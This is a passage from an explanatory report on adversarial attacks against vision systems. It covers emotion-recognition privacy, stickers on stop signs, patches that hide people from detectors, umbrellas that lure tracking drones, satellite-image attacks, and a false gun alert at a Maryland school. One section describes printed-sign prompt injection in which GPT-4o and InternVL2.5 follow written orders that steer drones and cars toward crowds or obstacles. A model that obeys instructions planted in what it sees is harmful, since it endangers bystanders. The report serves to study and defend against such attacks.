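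The girl who frowns needs an explanation to dispute her score, but that explanation could expose her face if it leaked. The school would serve her better by showing her a single map and then deleting it than by storing a full set of maps for every frame.

In membership inference, the attacker only wants to know whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Models often make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker submits a labelled picture, computes the loss and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. Membership can itself be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained an FER model on recordings of patients with depression, membership would reveal a diagnosis.

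The attack is useful only if it rarely flags the wrong people. Suppose 1% of a company's staff were patients, and the attack flags 60% of patients and 40% of everyone else. Of 10,000 staff, it would flag 60 patients and 3,960 others, so a flagged person would have only a 1.5% chance of being a patient. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made membership inference more accurate, but that work was not about FER.

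Before analysing a face, some developers try to remove the person's identity by replacing the face with an artificial one that keeps the expression. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that alters pictures before such a system processes them. Without the attack, face recognition models matched 0.17% of the artificial faces to the real person, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in a thousand. The attack raised this to 20% when the attacker had full knowledge of the part of the system that reads identity, and to 8.5% when the attacker used a substitute model. Filtering out fine detail first reduced the leak considerably. The practical danger is limited because someone who can alter the original picture can usually see the face in it.

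### Fooling the camera for self-protection

Baia and colleagues' filters count as an attack, but the attacker is the person in the photograph, and many people would side with them. How practical this protection is depends on what the person controls. Someone posting a holiday picture can filter it first, and a remote worker may be able to filter a webcam feed. A warehouse worker filmed by an employer's camera cannot filter the footage and controls only their own face.

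There is more evidence on protection against face recognition, but much of it is too optimistic. Published methods reportedly stop recognition in over 90% of cases. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared the evaluations of 13 such methods from 2021 to 2026 and found that most shrink the whole photograph, or a rough box around the face, to the network's input size. Deployed systems find the eyes, nose and mouth, rotate and scale the face to fit a template, and crop it. The protective changes therefore reach the network in a different form than in the tests.

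The researchers ran the same protected files through a realistic system. The share of photographs protected by a standard gradient attack fell from 54.8% to 24.4%. The protection rate of a method that concentrates its changes on the face fell less, from 92.9% to 86.0%. On Face++, a commercial face comparison service, the standard attack's protection rate was 13.1%, compared with 72.0% in the usual test.

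Most of the loss came from resampling, the step that computes new pixels when a picture changes size. Fine patterns depend on exactly where the computer samples the original, and moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the shrunken picture weakened the standard attack by up to 55.5 percentage points. When the researchers included the alignment step when calculating the changes, protection in the realistic system rose from 24.4% to 74.6%. So the failure is largely a design flaw that makers of these tools can correct, but people who relied on the earlier versions had much less protection than they thought.

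These figures are about identity, and there seems to be no comparable re-evaluation of emotion protection. FER systems often align and crop faces too, as Dong and colleagues did, so a similar loss is plausible. Photo filters might be less affected, though this is untested, because they change colour and brightness smoothly across the picture, and Parlayıcı and colleagues found that smooth changes survived small shifts better than fine ones. A person who posts a photograph also cannot update its protection when the company analysing it changes its model.

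### Tired and distracted drivers

In cars, a misread face can lead to physical injury. EU law has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024 and distraction warnings since July 2026. These systems do not need to label the driver's emotions. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), drowsiness detectors that monitor the driver check for frequent blinking, long eye closures, yawning and nodding. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) explains that a system can detect distraction by estimating the direction of the driver's gaze and comparing it with a region that counts as safe. An infrared lamp lets the camera work at night.

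One common measure of how open an eye is divides its height by its width:

openness = (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>) / 2*w*

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are the distances between the eyelids at two points and *w* is the width of the eye. If the eye is 30 pixels wide and both distances are 9 pixels, the openness is 0.3. If the distances shrink to 3 pixels, the openness falls to 0.1. The system then calculates PERCLOS, the share of recent time the eyes were nearly closed.

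Suppose a car warns the driver when their eyes have been closed for 15% of the last minute, or nine seconds. An attack that made half of the closed-eye frames look open would delay the warning until the eyes had been closed for 18 seconds of that minute. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres every second. A shorter time window would give an earlier warning but more false alarms, and an irritated driver may learn to ignore them.

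There is little direct evidence that such an attack would work. The closest study, *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023), tested adversarial examples on models that use heart-rate data instead of a camera. It also notes that most existing systems rely on lane position and steering movements. A pattern on a driver's glasses would not affect those measurements, so a car that combines them with a camera has a second check that an FER model usually lacks.

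The most likely attacker is the driver. Zhao and colleagues mention that companies can use drowsiness detection to limit the jobs they give to tired drivers, so a driver who is short of money has a reason to look alert. A stranger would find it much harder to put anything in front of a camera inside someone else's car. The required systems only warn, so a successful attack would remove a safeguard from a driver who was already tired or looking away, but it would not steer the car. Its effect on crashes depends on how often drivers heed the warnings.

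The EU rules also limit the privacy risk. They forbid manufacturers from passing the monitoring data to third parties and require that it be deleted immediately after processing, so an attacker has few stored outputs to invert.

### Bans on reading emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions. The tutoring program that scored the frowning pupil would therefore be illegal in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees. The Act's preamble describes these systems as limited in reliability, specificity and generalisability, which are failings that Barrett and colleagues also identified.

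The Act makes an exception for systems with a medical or safety purpose. Its preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion, so the ban does not cover a drowsiness detector for drivers. Outside work and education, emotion recognition remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires operators to tell people when they are exposed to it.

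California has now passed a narrower ban. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026) on 30 September 2026. With certain exceptions, it bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise a person's emotional state or to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). Before the signing, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that the bill covered both public and private employers and left other kinds of workplace surveillance legal. HR Katha's *California passes bill to ban AI tracking of workers' emotions, neural data* (2026) put the penalty at $500 per violation. A large company could easily afford that for a single breach, but not for thousands.

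California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January unless they specify another date, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. This law would therefore take effect on 1 January 2027. Because it regulates employers, it protects a school's teachers from emotion monitoring by the school, but not its pupils. Neither ban stops a shop from reading its customers' faces or a companion robot from reading its owner's.

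## Object classification: the stakes for physical safety

Cars, drones and security systems act on the labels that models give to objects. A car may brake because its camera system labels an object as a stop sign, and a security system that labels an object as a gun can bring armed police to a school. A wrong label can therefore get someone hurt within minutes, whereas errors in emotion recognition usually lead to an unfair score or an unsuitable reply.

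### From a label to an action

A car's object detector produces new boxes and labels many times a second. A tracker links boxes that seem to belong to the same object, so the car doesn't lose a stop sign when the detector misses it in one frame. The car may also check detections against a map of known signs, or against radar and laser scanners, which measure the distance to solid objects. Planning software uses the combined information to decide whether to brake. In many cars, though, sign recognition only displays a symbol on the dashboard, and the driver decides what to do.

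Few carmakers seem to check the camera's reading of a traffic sign against a map. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked at the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition in the United States. For 12 of the brands, they found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera.

A camera drone that follows a person steers by the box that its tracking model draws around them. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the model starts with a picture of the person and finds them again in each new frame. The drone turns, moves sideways or changes height to keep the box in the middle of the frame, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size.

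With a security camera, people usually check the software's label before acting on it. The software raises an alert when its score for an object, such as a gun, passes a threshold. Staff then look at the picture and decide whether to call the police.

### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known attack on a road sign. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had built the classifier themselves, so they knew everything about it. It recognised 17 kinds of American sign and was right on 91% of its test pictures. They calculated a sticker pattern that would work across many views, much as one would for an adversarial patch.

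In the laboratory tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to one side. The classifier chose the speed limit every time, sometimes by a small margin, such as 37% to 31% for stop from one position. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while a phone filmed from the car. The classifier chose the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames, although it had labelled every sampled frame of an unaltered sign correctly.

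They repeated the attack on another classifier, which they had trained mostly on German signs. This classifier labelled the stop sign as a speed limit 80 sign from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the video frames.

These rates describe a classifier working on its own, with no car acting on its labels. The researchers also cut the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures less carefully, the American classifier chose the speed limit about 70% of the time and made some kind of error about 90% of the time.

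A real car also needs a detector to find the sign. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cited several studies in which altered signs did not fool detectors, and said that self-driving vehicles more commonly use detectors than classifiers. By then, Eykholt and several colleagues had adapted their method to attack detectors, and that version was later used against cars sold to the public.

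### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, borrowed or rented four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits (one could do both). The researchers recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the adapted version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. They had no access to the cars' software, so they calculated each pattern using two public detectors and relied on it also working on the cars.

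This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The researchers tested each three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when it should have.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies' transfer tests.

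The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. One of the two successful patterns came from the adapted sticker method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

Three runs are too few to rule out any one attack, since a pattern that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. But 28 such failures are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the tests are good evidence that these patterns rarely transfer to commercial cars. The two successes show that an attack can make a commercial car miss a stop sign, but not that the car would drive through the junction, since the driver could still see the sign.

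### Why remembering a sign matters

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory explained part of the gap. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every trial. The speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot, and the stop symbol stayed on until then.

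The researchers call this spatial memorisation. The system stores a sign and its position, and deletes them only when the car has passed that position. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after it goes out of view.

A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise the sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide it has to fool the system every time it looks. Suppose stickers cause a misreading in 84.8% of looks, as in Eykholt and colleagues' driving test. If the car takes five independent looks and uses the majority reading, the attack succeeds 97% of the time. If a single correct reading is enough, the attack succeeds only 44% of the time (0.848<sup>5</sup>), or about 4% with 20 looks.

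Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. They divide the approach to the sign into *m* stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the attack works in stretch *i*, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f<sub>m</sub>*

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *f<sub>m</sub>*)

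If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign 3.1% of the time but gets the car to show a false one 96.9% of the time. Memory therefore protects against hidden signs and makes false ones more dangerous.

The researchers used the first formula to reassess the three hiding attacks, using printed patterns they photographed outdoors. The table compares the usual measure, the average share of frames in which the detector misses the sign, with the estimated chance that a car with memory would miss it altogether. SIB and FTE are Wang and colleagues' abbreviations for the other two attacks.

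| Attack | Full knowledge: frames | Full knowledge: whole approach | Transfer: frames | Transfer: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted sticker method | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A single weakness can make an attack fail. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the sticker method hid the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car that remembers earlier detections would probably have stored the sign by the time it passed.

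The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which is probably not quite true, because the same pattern in the same light tends to succeed or fail several times in a row. That would make hiding a sign easier than the table suggests and showing a false one harder than the second formula implies.

The slow test speed may also have helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, which gives the system far fewer chances to store the sign. Nobody has checked whether the 28 failed combinations would also fail in normal traffic.

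Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that missed stop signs had it and the car without it resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software to find out why the cars differed. They suggest that the manufacturer of the vulnerable car may have adjusted it to avoid false alarms, or may still use an older model.

False signs could be the bigger danger, since a car that brakes hard for a nonexistent stop sign may be hit from behind. For one published attack of this kind, Wang and colleagues estimate a success rate of 87.6% when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and 64.2% when the attack is built on a different detector. They did not try false signs on the four cars.

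They did not test stickers that turn one sign into another either. The result would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. If it does, the stickers have to work when the car is close to the sign, and if not, they have to work from far away, where they cover few pixels in the camera image.

### Hiding a person from a camera

Stop signs all look alike, so it is easier to calculate a pattern for them than for people, who differ in height, clothing and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, were among the first to try to fool a detector of people. They designed a square patch, about 40 centimetres wide, that a person holds in front of their body. They attacked YOLOv2, a popular public detector whose weights they had.

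The researchers added the patch digitally to a standard set of pedestrian pictures and measured recall, the share of people that the detector found. Recall fell from 100% to 26.5%. A patch of random noise reduced it only to 87.1%, so most of the effect came from the patch's calculated pattern rather than from covering part of the body. The 100% starting figure is artificial because the researchers used the detector's own results on the original pictures as the correct answers.

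The patch's effectiveness depended heavily on which score it was designed to lower. The most effective version lowered the detector's score for the presence of any object. A version that lowered only the score for "person" left recall at 77.6%, and the detector tended to give such patches another label. One looked like a teddy bear to both people and the detector.

The evidence for the printed patch is much weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and report that it generally seemed to work well, but they give no success rate. The holder had to keep it in the right position, and the patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. An intruder would therefore need to know roughly which detector a building uses.

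Later researchers put such patterns on clothes. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes patches on T-shirts and separate patches for the face, arms and legs. It also describes a patch that can go anywhere in the picture and make a detector miss every object. This patch cut one YOLO detector's mean average precision, a score lowered by both missed objects and false reports, from 65.7% to 0.02%.

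Thermal cameras record heat instead of colour, so attacks on them need a different approach. One group fooled thermal detectors with small light bulbs, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) uses 3D modelling to attack such detectors.

Pedestrians have no reason to hide from cars, so the most likely users of these patterns are intruders or people who object to surveillance. But a shirt worn for privacy could also make its wearer harder for a car to detect, if the car's detector is similar to the one the shirt was designed to evade.

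### Drones that follow people

An attack can make a following drone lose its target or fly closer to it. The drone tries to keep the box that its tracker draws around the target the same size, so it moves forward when an attacker shrinks the box. If a drone follows a person from 12 metres away and a pattern makes the tracker return a box half as tall as it should be, the drone flies forward until the box is back to its original height, at 6 metres from the person.

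Xie and colleagues printed such patterns on umbrellas. The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, and the tracker locks on to a small part of the pattern. Some versions contain finer patterns inside larger ones. As the drone approaches, its camera picks up more detail, the tracker's box shrinks again, and the drone comes closer still.

The researchers first attacked four tracking models that they knew completely. For safety, somebody carried the drone forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. They tested the nested patterns on two of the models, and the drone ended up within half a metre every time. The ordinary patterns never brought it that close.

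The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. Only one of their umbrellas worked, and its pattern looked like a standing person.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres six times and within 6 metres three times |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Came close enough to crash six times |
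| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Came close enough to crash eight times |

Xie and colleagues chose 9 metres because a net gun can catch a drone at that distance, and they caught the Mini 4 Pro with one in a demonstration. A recording of its controller's screen shows the box shrinking on to the umbrella as the drone flies forward at 5 metres per second, which is good evidence that the pattern caused the approach. The Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre, and the researchers suspect that it checks its tracking in ways that the two lighter drones do not.

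These results are stronger than those for road signs in one respect, because commercial drones moved in response to the attack. The true rates are uncertain, however, because each drone made only ten flights. The physical danger was also small, since the two drones that crashed are very light.

The person under the umbrella may well have a good reason to use it. Police and border forces use drones to follow people, but so do stalkers, and Xie and colleagues point out that a victim could capture a drone to identify its pilot. They also mention drones that carry explosives, though pulling one of those closer would be dangerous.

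The umbrella attracts little attention. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, only 5.9% found the pattern suspicious, and 78.6% saw nothing unusual about using an umbrella on a dry day.

### Written orders for robots

Some experimental robots use a general vision-language model to decide what to do. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether an attacker could command such a robot with a printed sign. They assumed the attacker knew the robot's task and its makers' standing instructions to the model, and could test signs on the model beforehand.

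They tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, on three tasks. In one, a drone had to make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one, and the sign directed it to the crowded one. In another, a police drone had to find a patrol car, and the sign made an ordinary car look like one. In the third, a driving task, a car had to choose a manoeuvre, for instance while pedestrians were crossing in front of it. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures that were not used to design the signs.

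| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The researchers added these signs to the pictures digitally. They also tested printed signs with a small robotic car that should have stopped because another vehicle was blocking its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 4.3% of the pictures from its camera. That rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with a sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with a sign beside it.

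GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the obstacle. In one case it wrote that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then took the sign to mean that moving forward was safe.

How often a sign works depends on its wording and colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time. Well-chosen colours raised this to 72.8%, but a poorly worded sign succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even with the same effort spent on its colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in some driving scenes, so bystanders may not understand the sign.

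These results all come from research systems. Even without an attack, InternVL2.5 sent the robotic car towards the obstacle in about one in six pictures, which makes it too unreliable to drive. The experiments are a warning to companies that plan to give such models control of vehicles, but they are weak evidence about cars already on the road, which mostly use dedicated detectors.

### A false alarm with no attacker

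A false positive can endanger people even when nobody intends it. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of crisps and put it in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the bag.

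The school's cameras ran software from the company Omnilert that looks for guns. *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, a statement from Baltimore County Public Schools, gives the following timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** The system issued an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after school hours.
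- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

People had therefore corrected the model's error within two minutes, but this did not stop the response. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the principal acted after viewing the original alert. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the alerts' design could contribute to such mistakes, because someone who enlarged the picture or watched the video on a phone might not notice the cancellation. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad events have "multiple failure points".

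The inspector general also found that a combination of the student's hand movements, the object's position and its reflections had set off the alert, rather than the crisp packet alone. According to a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, the system put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's staff had looked at the alert before passing it on. The company maintains that the system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review.

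The students' lawyers stress in *Omnilert*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, that all four teenagers are Black. The inspector general rejected the claim that the system was racially biased, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The students want a court to bar the county from using the software until the county has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations.

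Baltimore County's system watches more than 7,000 cameras, so even a very low error rate produces many false alarms. If each camera ran for ten hours a day and wrongly reported a gun once in 1,000 hours, the system would make 70 false reports a day. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. At that rate, about three of the 70 would still reach the schools every day.

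The lawsuit claims that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives. Matthews notes that the inspector general made a narrower finding, that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required anyone to notify the police. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more real guns. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. A student injured there alleges that the software was running and failed to detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has ruled on the allegation.

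The inspector general's recommendations mostly concern the people who handle the alerts. The Baltimore Banner reports that the recommendations include a review of how many people receive alerts, a single app that shows everyone the same information, and training twice a year.

The case was not an attack, but it shows that an attacker might be able to send armed police after someone with just an ordinary object or a toy gun, without having to calculate an adversarial pattern.

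### Cutting the sign down instead

The tests on commercial cars strengthen Gilmer and colleagues' objection that an attacker can knock a stop sign down instead. That defeats every camera and human driver, whereas Wang and colleagues' patterns hid one kind of sign from one car out of four. Sabotage has also killed people. In 1996, three teenagers died at a junction in Florida where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter for removing it, but an appeals court later overturned the verdicts. No death from an adversarial pattern on a road sign appears to be publicly known.

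The objection is convincing when an attacker wants a quick crash and doesn't care who gets hurt, but weaker when the attacker wants to stay hidden. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to look like graffiti, which most people ignore. After a crash, investigators would find a legible stop sign and might blame the driver or the carmaker. Other attacks leave even less evidence. An attacker can fold up the umbrella, and Burbano and colleagues describe an attacker who shows written orders on a portable screen and then deletes them.

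An attacker can also choose whom to harm. Human drivers can still read an altered sign, so the attack might suit someone who wants to ruin one manufacturer's reputation or stop one company's delivery robots. This selectivity also limits the damage. Suppose 2,000 cars a day pass the sign, 5% of them are a vulnerable model, and 1% of their drivers rely on the dashboard alone. The attack would then affect one car a day, while a missing sign could mislead every driver who didn't know the junction. If the cars drove themselves, all 100 vulnerable cars might fail to stop.

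The most important difference from human drivers is that cars with the same camera and software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, while a trick that deceives one person may not deceive the next. An attacker who finds a pattern that works can print copies for hundreds of junctions. Wang and colleagues estimate that the brands in their sample account for a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. A single pattern would probably work on a smaller share, since a brand may use different systems in different models.

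Someone still has to put up each copy, which takes about as long as ordinary vandalism of the signs. Once anyone notices the pattern, the manufacturer can send the same correction to every affected car.

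## Satellite image analysis: the stakes for national security

Satellites and drones take far more pictures than people can examine, so governments use models to choose which ones analysts see. An attack that interferes with this choice could make a state overlook a missile launcher or waste a missile on a wooden decoy. The attacker may be another government, with more time, money and inside information than someone who puts stickers on a road sign to fool an image classifier.

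### How models sift imagery

In a typical search, a model scores every patch of ground by how closely it resembles the target, and people then examine the highest-scoring patches. In 2017 a team at the University of Missouri used this method to look for surface-to-air missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The search took 42 minutes on average, roughly 80 times faster than a search by eye, with similar accuracy.

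Armies use similar models to find tanks, ships and aircraft, and to follow vehicles in drone video. Some models also identify the type of object, for instance distinguishing a bomber from a transport plane.

Analysts monitor arms treaties by counting silos or bombers in satellite images to check whether a state has kept to the number it promised. Models that compare images from different dates can point them to new construction. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned deliberate concealment that would impede such checks. Concealment can also draw attention to a site. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. Domes hid the work at many of the sites, but rows of identical domes in a desert are easy to recognise.

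Models compare satellite images taken before and after an earthquake or flood to grade the damage to each building. Rescue teams used one such system, xView2, after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Few people have a reason to attack it, but rescuers have little time to check its output.

### Missing launchers and false ones

An attacker may want the model to miss something that is there (a false negative) or to detect something that isn't (a false positive). These errors create different problems for analysts.

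Suppose a model scans a million patches of ground, 50 of which contain a missile launcher. It flags 40 of the launchers and, by mistake, 0.1% of the other patches, or about 1,000. Analysts then have 1,040 pictures to check. If an attack hides half of the launchers that the model would have flagged, they have 1,020. They are unlikely to notice the difference, and they never see the 20 missing pictures. If the enemy instead sets out 3,000 convincing decoys, analysts have 4,040 pictures to check. At 1,000 pictures a day, this takes them about four days, by which time the real launchers may have moved.

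Zhang and colleagues at RAND describe the same two options as stealth and deception. They point out that a flood of false reports may eventually force analysts to ignore the model. But each decoy that an analyst exposes also gives the defender a training example. A successful hiding attack provides none, so it can keep working for longer.

The attacker's choice depends on its purpose. A state that breaks a treaty wants to keep its extra missiles hidden for years, while an army under fire may be satisfied if the enemy bombs the wrong field that week.

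### Altering the picture file

Attacks succeed most often when they alter the image file after the satellite has taken the picture. Mei and colleagues tested many standard classifiers on a collection of aerial scenes, giving the attacker full knowledge of each model. Under the strongest attack they tried, every classifier was right less than 0.05% of the time.

An attacker may not need to know the model in such detail. Many developers of satellite models start from a public network trained on everyday photographs and retrain only its last layers. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*. They chose a group of values inside the public network and calculated one faint pattern that, added to any picture, pushed those values to extremes. A model built on the network has the same internal values, so the pattern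 disrupts it too. Without seeing the models they attacked or knowing what those models did, the researchers cut their accuracy by 48% on one collection of pictures and 60% on another.

Other attacks target models that recognize particular types of aircraft and ship. In *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) blended parts of different images while calculating the changes meant to fool a classifier, so that those changes depended less on any one background. When they used one common network as a substitute for the target, their success rate against unseen aircraft classifiers was on average 17.28% higher than that of earlier methods.

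In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models using 500 pairs of images from two collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU. They altered one image in each pair so that a model would describe it as if it were the other, the target image. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. They calculated the changes on five public vision encoders, without access to the models they attacked. Their method first finds the parts of the image that matter most for moving it towards the target description, then matches those parts to corresponding details in the target image.

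| Model | UCM picture described as SIRI-WHU | SIRI-WHU picture described as UCM |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| GeoChat (made for satellite images) | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat (made for satellite images) | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 70.6% |

A language model scored how similar the two descriptions were, and an attempt counted as a success if the score was above 0.5 out of 1. This threshold is stricter than the 0.3 that Zhao and colleagues used for everyday photographs, and no unaltered picture exceeded it. In one example, models described a residential area as a car park full of cars. GeoChat and TeoChat, two models trained on satellite images, were easier to fool than the general model GPT-5-mini.

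Attacks that work well on everyday photographs often did badly on these satellite images. M-Attack, whose inventors reported success rates of over 90% on older OpenAI models, had success rates of only 11.8% and 20.4% on GPT-5-mini. Fu and colleagues think this is because a model has to combine small details with the overall layout to interpret a satellite scene, so an attack has to change both. GPT-5-mini dates from 2025, and the experiment does not show how well the attacks would work on models from late 2026.

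### Fog that nobody could make

Satellite images often contain haze, so haze can disguise an attack. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with Perlin noise, a technique that film and game makers use to draw clouds from smooth random patches of light and dark. They combined six layers of it, each with details half the size and half the strength of the layer before, then adjusted the fog in 20 small steps to make a classifier misread the scene.

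The adjusted fog fooled the classifiers it was designed for in 96.8% of attempts on one collection and nearly 100% on another. Fog designed on three networks fooled five others in an average of 51.6% of attempts on the first collection and 83.7% on the second. Ordinary fog of the same density did much less harm, leaving most models with over 90% of their usual accuracy. The attack also survived JPEG compression and filtering better than the usual pixel changes did.

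The settings suggest that the fog is partly a cover for a more familiar kind of attack. Each step changes the fog layer by 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. The fog layer is 80% adjustable and 20% plain white, and it makes up 60% of the final picture. Apart from the effect of a slight blur after each step, 20 steps can therefore change a pixel by at most

20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6

This is within the usual range for faint digital attacks. The fog also cuts the picture's contrast to 40% of the original, so the same change has more influence than it would on a clear day.

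The attack that *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* calls physically plausible is plausible only in how the images look. Nobody can arrange real fog over a town in a calculated pattern. An army can lay a smokescreen, but smoke blocks the view for people as well as models.

All of these attacks require access to the file. Zhang and colleagues excluded them from their study, reasoning that an enemy inside a military network could do more harm in other ways than by altering pixels. As with poisoning, however, a subtle attack may suit an enemy who wants to stay hidden.

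### One place, many passes

An attacker without access to the image file has to change something on the ground, and the change must keep working each time a satellite returns. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) simulated this problem in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, using a large public dataset with several satellite images of the same places taken at different times. A crop field, for example, may be green in one image and bare in the next.

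The researchers chose 66 places with at least eight usable views each. For each place, they calculated a flat coloured square to put in the middle of the scene, scaled to the same size on the ground in every view. They designed the squares to make a classifier label the scene a crop field, hospital, office building or park, and they had full knowledge of that classifier. The table shows how often it gave the intended label.

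| Side of the square | Designed on one view | Designed on four views |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 metres | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 metres | 19.2% | 53.1% |

A square designed for one picture tends to fail in others. One square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building, but the classifier still recognised the helipad in a second, very similar picture. Designing the square on four views helped a great deal, as did making it larger. Large sites such as stadiums and shopping centres were hard to disguise because the square covered too little of the picture.

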